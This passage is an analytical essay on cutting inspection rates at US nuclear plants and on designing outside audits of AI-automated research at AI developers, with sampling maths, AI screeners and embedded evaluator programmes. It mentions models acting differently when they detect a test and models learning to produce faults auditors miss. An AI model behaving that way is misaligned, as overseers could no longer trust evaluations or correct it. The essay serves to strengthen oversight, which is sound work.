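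*Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, reports that the first decision adds about 35 hours a year to the staff's plan and the second removes about 117. That would bring the total to roughly 1,163 hours, a cut of about 42%, though the agency still gives the figure as 38%. At least two resident inspectors will continue to work at each plant.

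The staff argue mainly that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. Accident precursors, which are failures or upsets that could have led to a serious accident, fell by about 60% over 25 years. Sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as common since 2020 as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Congress and the President had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, put the savings in oversight at about $9 million and 40 full-time posts, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

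Shutdowns and precursors are good measures for this purpose because they do not depend much on how hard inspectors look, but they do not show why plants improved. The staff credit modifications and better maintenance, but plants made those improvements while expecting inspections. The staff also favoured cutting procedures that had produced few findings. Few findings could mean that inspections in that area are unnecessary, or that they work as a deterrent.

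*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls the comparison of hours somewhat misleading. Inspections took nearly 2,400 hours a year per site from 2007 to 2012, so the agency had already cut them by more than the staff's starting and ending figures suggest. Crowell also objected that the engineering inspections had changed only in 2023 and that nobody had yet properly reviewed how well the new version worked. The commissioners cancelled the planned review and replaced it with one 24 months after the latest change. Crowell had voted for yearly engineering inspections and opposed making them less frequent without a thorough review first.

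Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argued that engineering inspections should not be judged by how serious their findings are. They look for equipment that is close to failing, and their value appears only when that equipment is needed in an emergency. Under the new schedule, a hidden design fault would last three times as long on average as under yearly visits. Other inspections may find it sooner, and Morgan Lewis (2026) reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* that Nieh expects them to sample engineering work as needed. The staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss some hidden problems without large teams and detailed design studies.

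Independence was another concern. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright supported the deeper engineering cut but wanted to keep the problem-resolution team because it brings a fresh perspective that resident inspectors cannot. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). In a separate security decision, the commissioners chose to stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028. Each plant will then run its own drill while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A plant that designs its own drill can make it easier to pass, so how well the drills test security will depend heavily on how closely the NRC checks their design.

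The improvement in the fleet's average performance is also weak evidence about the worst plant. The staff acknowledge that the trend in precursors does not measure the performance of any single reactor, and Crowell points to serious problems at individual plants in the 2000s. *ISO 2859-1* would lower the rate for each supplier based on its own record, but the NRC has lowered the baseline for every plant at once. It still sends extra inspectors to plants that do badly, but it has weakened the trigger for doing so. Under changes approved in January 2026, several white findings no longer add up to move a plant into the next level of oversight, which makes repetition matter less. White findings that a plant identifies itself no longer count in the Action Matrix, which rewards honest reporting, though inspectors still follow them up.

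### Whether anyone would notice the harm

The NRC has also changed which problems its inspectors document. Inspectors used to document a problem if they judged it more than minor, and they often disagreed about where that line fell. Under the new criteria, a problem must generally have had an actual effect, such as leaving a safety system unable to work. A loss of safety margin that leaves the system working will usually count as minor. Plants still have to correct minor problems, but the number of published findings will fall even if plants get no better. The NRC states that it expects this in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

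The new criteria may well be more consistent, but findings from before and after 2026 will not be comparable. Applying the old and new criteria side by side for a while would have solved this, as with the PCAOB's proposed grades.

That leaves shutdowns and precursors, which are too rare to give a quick answer. Suppose American reactors have ten precursors a year. If the true rate rose by half, a test that seldom raises false alarms would miss the rise about 40% of the time, even with two years of data. The new engineering inspection took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), and many plants will not have had an inspection under it by the time of its 24-month review.

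The March decision allows the staff to adjust the programme again if they see "a significant decline in safety performance", but does not define such a decline. Crowell had asked the staff to specify, by the end of 2026, which indicators they would use and what results would show that the changes had done harm. The decision omits that request but calls for a broader assessment of the combined effect of these and other changes. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to Nieh that the breadth of the changes raised significant questions about whether the agency had adequately evaluated their combined effect.

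Restoring the old rate would also require staff. Crowell told senators that the NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts. The commissioners also want to train regional inspectors for licensing work, which will make sense if reactor applications increase but could leave few experienced inspectors free to return to inspections.

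The case for some reduction is reasonable, given how much plants have improved. The weak points are the deep cut in engineering visits before anyone had evaluated the previous cut, and the lack of a defined result that would reverse the new one.

### Lowering a rate step by step

An organisation that wants to review less can avoid most of these problems by doing things in order:

1. Measure the starting point. Record the fault rate in random reviews, the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and at least one outcome that does not depend on reviewers, such as accidents or customers' complaints.
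2. Check that the penalty is still large enough to deter cheating at the lower rate.
3. Write down the condition for restoring the old rate, and set aside the money and reviewers to do it.
4. Lower the rate for half of the teams, chosen by lot, and by no more than half. Leave the definition of a fault, the penalties and the reviewers as they are.
5. Wait for at least two full review cycles, since people need time to notice the change. Then draw a large random sample from both halves and have reviewers examine it without knowing which half each item came from. Detecting a rise in the fault rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 items from each half, so a small organisation will see only large changes.
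6. Extend the lower rate to everyone if the two halves do not differ by more than a margin fixed in advance. Do not cut again until another round of measurement.

Several warning signs can appear before the comparison is complete. Teams may spend less time on work just after passing a review, report fewer of their own problems or leave repairs overdue. Reviewers may catch fewer seeded errors because they have less practice. Reviewer vacancies are another warning sign, especially where a plan relies on the people who remain. The NRC now expects more from its resident inspectors, but it reported that seven of its resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, which was better than in earlier years.

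The condition for restoring the old rate should be simple enough that nobody can argue about whether it has been met. For example, the old rate could return if any batch of 20 random reviews contains two or more serious faults. With perfect reviewers, this would happen in 6% of batches when 2% of items have serious faults, and in 82% when 15% do. The old rate should then return automatically, without a new decision or budget, and stay in place until the organisation has gone through the whole process of qualifying for the lower rate again.

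## A worked design: outside review of AI research at a developer

Companies that build advanced AI now use their own models to do much of the research behind the next ones. The models produce work faster than people can read it, so an outside reviewer can check only a small share.

### More code and fewer comments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of the work from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can approve such work without understanding it.

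They also looked for signs that people were reviewing code less closely. They had no access to the companies' private code, so they studied proposed changes to 2,135 public code collections, mostly from AI developers. The amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted per quarter nearly tripled between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per 1,000 lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left about 1.4 where the change showed traces of AI use and 1.8 where it did not. Yet people still reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, so a count of reviews would have missed the decline.

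The drop in comments per line could have causes other than reviewers understanding less. Long changes may need fewer comments per line, especially if software generated part of them, and reviewers may now leave small corrections to automatic tools. But we have other reasons to worry about sensitivity. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research on automation that long use of AI weakens the attention and skill reviewers need. For example, people who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely.

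### Questioning the people responsible

Bodkin and his co-authors propose a "comprehension audit", in which outsiders test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Each piece, which they call a contribution, might be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution can include hundreds of code changes, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

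An audit goes through these steps:

1. The auditors choose a contribution because it is important, new or shows signs of weak human review, or they draw it at random. They read the code, results and records without telling the team.
2. They may then decide that a meeting is unnecessary and write a short report explaining why. They can't do this with contributions drawn at random, which always go to a meeting.
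3. The team learns of the audit when the auditors schedule the meeting, with too little notice to catch up on work it never understood. Its managers propose who attends, and the auditors can call in others who did the work.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, the auditors ask how the contribution works, why the team built it that way and how it can fail. The team can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
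5. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.

After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. The pause continues during an appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. A team that never holds the meeting faces the same pause as one that fails. The company should not discipline individuals, because fear of discipline would encourage them to hide what they do not know.

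Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, the code turns out to fill in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so the software could promote a version based on results it never produced. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened. Every change to the software had passed its automatic tests and been reviewed by a human.

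To help set the number of audits, they calculate how many random ones it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hold only if failures are independent and auditors never miss one. If auditors notice 80% of failures, they need 28 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 10%.

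A team can pass this grading despite an error of scientific judgment. In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result, discards the first run and admits having no justification for discarding it. The team passes because it understands what it did. Bodkin and his co-authors want the grade to measure only understanding, so they leave errors of scientific judgment to the recommendations. A reviewer who cares about safety also needs to grade whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

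Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. The proposed trial would involve 22 audits over about three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a trial that found no gaps would not show whether staff understand their work or the audits fail to detect gaps. Seeded errors could help distinguish the two. For example, the organisers could ask a team, with its consent, to present a contribution it had not worked on, and see whether auditors who had not been told noticed.

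### How much access auditors need

Auditors can do this only if the company lets them see its research. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can justify:

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system from outside, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
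| 2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety cases, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

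They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. Bodkin and his co-authors say level 2 would give auditors enough access and time for comprehension audits.

Independence requirements also get stricter at higher levels. At level 1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they must also disclose the terms of their engagement, avoid relying too heavily on one client for income, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The money must come from someone other than the audited company only at level 3. The evidence from Gujarat, where plants paid their own auditors, suggests requiring this at a lower level.

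Brundage and colleagues borrow several arrangements from other industries. Companies planning a merger let a separate team read sensitive files in a closed environment, and AI developers could do the same for auditors. Regulators of food, medical devices and car emissions run their own test facilities, which makes it harder for a company to watch the tests and prepare for them. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence, and AI auditors should draw an adverse conclusion from an unjustified refusal. Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to check the auditors. For level 4, they look to the verification of arms-control treaties, where inspectors must assume the other side may cheat.

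They mainly warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a wrong picture of the company. A company may control its public model well while its researchers use a more capable internal model with wider permissions. The list auditors sample from therefore has to include internal work.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from greater demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but their costs, which Brundage and his co-authors describe as very uncertain, deserve an independent check.

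### Forty reviews of 2,000 contributions

Suppose a developer has 40 ten-person research teams, and each team completes 50 contributions a quarter. Outside auditors can review 40 of these 2,000 contributions. They draw 25 at random from recently completed work, about two a week, and choose the other 15 because of warning signs. A contribution fails if nobody can explain an important part of it or if the evidence does not support its conclusion.

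If auditors notice 80% of failures, the random reviews give these chances of detection:

| True failure rate | At least one failure found | Two or more found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% |
| 25% | Over 99% | 97% |

The random reviews are therefore likely to expose a widespread loss of understanding but can easily miss an occasional one. A quarter with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. After four such quarters, the limit falls to about 4%, provided the company's models and methods have not changed much.

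The sensitivity of 0.8 is an assumption. Peer reviewers caught only about 30% of planted errors, and at that sensitivity the chance of finding a failure when 10% of contributions fail would be 53%. Auditors here would have access to more, including the code, the data and the people who did the work, and by the trial's estimate they would also spend about 45 hours on each review.

The 15 targeted reviews matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 contributions would fail, and that 100 contributions show warning signs, including ten of the 20. Reviewing 15 of those 100 gives a 74% chance of finding a failure, and the random reviews raise that chance to about 78%. If the signs don't help predict failure, the 40 reviews together have only a 28% chance. Useful signs might be a sudden rise in a team's output combined with fewer review comments, or a new method that few people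 at the company know. The auditors should publish the two sets of results separately, since only the random set is representative.

The auditors should review every contribution in which a single fault could do serious harm, such as the software that monitors the company's models or the plan for its largest training run. These reviews should be in addition to the 40 contributions chosen at random.

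If a team neglects a single ordinary contribution, its chance of getting caught is only 1%, so to deter this a halt would have to take away about 99 times the working time the team saved. A team that neglects all 50 of its contributions in a quarter has a 40% chance of getting caught. If skipping the effort to understand each one saves two working days, the team saves 100 days. Suppose that, once caught, it has to go back and study all 50. A halt that takes away about 150 more working days, or three weeks for a team of ten, is then enough to remove the incentive to neglect the work. This works only if the halt causes a real loss, which it might not if the team can spend the three weeks on another project.

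After one failure, the auditors should look for the cause and check other contributions that share that cause. Two failures among the 25 random reviews should automatically trigger another 25, paid for from money set aside in advance. This would happen 61% of the time if 10% of contributions would fail, and 2% of the time if 1% would. If the second set also contains two failures, the company should stop releases that depend on the affected units, and the higher review rate should continue for at least a year.

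The developer should not choose or directly pay the auditors. It can pay a fixed charge into a fund run by a body like the one Brundage and his co-authors propose. That body would assign a qualified group by lot for three years and pay it a flat fee. Forty reviews a quarter would take about 1,800 hours, or three to four full-time auditors. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reviews would cost about $1.5 million a year. The same body should have a second group re-examine a few contributions that passed.

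Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. Bodkin and colleagues note that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that these organisations have few possible clients, most of which give them access voluntarily. Even with only three or four groups to choose from, picking the reviewer by lottery stops a developer from dropping the strictest one.

### Adding an AI screener

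A language model could read all 2,000 contributions and score how likely each is to be sound. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for deciding how far to trust such scores. An expert reviews every item that scores below a threshold and a random share of the items above it. The designer chooses what share of all faulty items may escape review, and the rule adjusts the threshold to meet that target.

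Suppose the target is 10%, scores run from 0 to 1, and experts check 5% of the items above the threshold. With a small step size of 0.01, each fault that experts find below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001, and each fault they find above it raises the threshold by 0.17. The increase is much larger because experts check only one in 20 items above the threshold, so each fault they find there counts as about 20.

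Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works however the AI's errors arise, even if they change in response to past reviews. The share of faults that escape differs from the target by at most:

(1/η + 1/γ)/*n*

Here η is the step size, γ is the share of high-scoring items that experts check, and *n* is the expected number of faulty items. In the example, the limit is 120/*n*. If 10% of contributions are faulty, *n* is 200 in the first quarter and the limit is 60 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Lowering it to 5 points takes 2,400 faulty items, or three years. A larger step would lower the limit faster, but a single fault found above the threshold could then force experts to review nearly everything for a while. The researchers say the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and they offer a different measure for such cases.

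The rule suits a service that makes many thousands of small decisions, such as screening requests to a chatbot. Here it would need far more than 40 reviews a quarter, since checking 5% of the 1,900 high-scoring contributions alone takes 95. The auditors can still apply the principle behind it by choosing the 15 targeted reviews from the lowest scores and continuing to draw the other 25 from all 2,000 contributions, so that people regularly check what the screener passed.

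If the screener passes 1,900 contributions, about 24 of the 25 random reviews will fall among them. Suppose auditors find faults in two of the 24. Allowing for the faults they miss, about 10% of the passed contributions, or roughly 200, are faulty. The true number could be from about 25 to 640, so one quarter's results can show that the screener is unsafe to rely on, but not that it is safe.

The proof also assumes that experts never miss a fault in an item they review. If they notice only 80% of faults, the rule can meet its 10% target for the faults they can see while 28% of all faults escape. Auditors should reach their own judgment before they see the screener's score. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision first.

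### How models differ from staff

Most of the evidence on sampled review comes from people who make mistakes independently, whereas 40 teams using copies of one model can all make the same mistake. This makes repair easier, because auditors who find the mistake once know what to search for in all 2,000 contributions. It also makes auditors' blind spots more dangerous. Suppose the model repeats one kind of fault in 10% of contributions. If auditors have a separate 80% chance of noticing each instance, as in the design above, 25 random reviews have an 88% chance of finding the fault. If there is instead an 80% chance that auditors always recognise this kind of fault and a 20% chance that they never do, the chance of finding it falls to 74%, and no number of extra reviews would raise it above 80%.

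A screener built on the same model may share its blind spots. The auditors could use a model from a different developer, perhaps one they can run on the company's own machines to keep its research confidential. They could easily test the screener on hundreds of seeded errors, which would reveal some of what it misses. A company's record can also go out of date as soon as its teams switch to a new model, because clean reviews of work done with the old model provide little evidence about the new one's faults. The auditors should then restart their count of clean reviews.

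Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Hospitals apparently provided better care while inspectors were there, but nobody could repeat the same week without the inspectors. With a model, auditors can run the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results. They should also examine logs of the model's ordinary work, chosen after the work is finished, because a test that looks realistic to people may still contain clues that the model can detect.

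Penalties also work differently for a model, because they act as training signals, as in the experiment with audited scores. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setup in which a company uses rewards to train one model to solve problems and another to audit it. The auditing model gains reward when it catches a bad answer, loses a little for each audit, and loses more if it flags a good answer as bad.

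In their equilibrium, the solving model gives good answers at the rate that makes auditing only just worthwhile:

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false accusation)

With a reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.1 and a false-accusation cost of 0.2, this is 75%. The formula does not include the solving model's penalty. If a larger penalty quadruples the gap between that model's reward and its punishment, the auditing model checks a quarter as often, and 25% of the answers are still bad. Committing to a fixed review rate avoids this, as it does in the inspection game, and that is a good reason not to train the auditing model to save on audits.

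Agarwal and colleagues try another remedy, a third program that keeps adjusting the rewards of the other two. In programming tests with a model of 7 billion parameters, this cut false answers by up to 52%. The model is small, and the researchers could check its answers by running the code.

If a developer trains its model on the auditors' findings, the model might learn to produce faults that the auditors don't notice. Keeping some findings out of training and using them only to measure progress would help reveal this. The consequences of a failed review should fall mainly on the company and the managers who decide how to use the model.

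### What developers have agreed to

In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees.

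Anthropic announced in October that it had started outside review with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

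OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents these assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

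| | Worked design | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | An outside body, by lot | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they examine | A random and a targeted sample of research, plus all critical work | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four questions about whether models subvert controls |
| Access to staff | Anyone who did the work | Roughly that of internal risk assessors | Pre-approved staff, others through OpenAI |
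| Limits on publication | Redaction of confidential details only | Narrow redactions, open to public challenge | Redactions, and restrictions on what staff say |

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

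The rule on publishing what employees say is a particular concern because an assessor could learn of a serious fault from a researcher and be unable to report it. Apollo Research, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), says it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four groups are good choices, but concludes that the programme does not meet the commitment to employee-level access.

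Both companies still choose their reviewers and can decline to invite them back. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a similar limit on disclosure. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models but approved which private information it could publish. The review covered whole companies instead of single products, and METR designed it to be repeated, so it is a useful basis for regular checks.

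OpenAI's four assessments each focus on a chosen subject, so they could miss a loss of understanding in ordinary research. Even 25 random reviews a quarter would help detect such a loss. Bodkin and his co-authors note that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's promise includes testing whether staff understand the work, although the access Anthropic has given METR might be enough for a trial.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further than voluntary promises by requiring yearly audits from 2028. Developers can't end reviews that the law requires, but a year is a long time in AI research. If each review has an 88% chance of exposing a bad habit, yearly reviews would take nearly eight months on average to find it, and quarterly ones about two. A developer could meet the yearly requirement and also have its auditors sample a few contributions every week.
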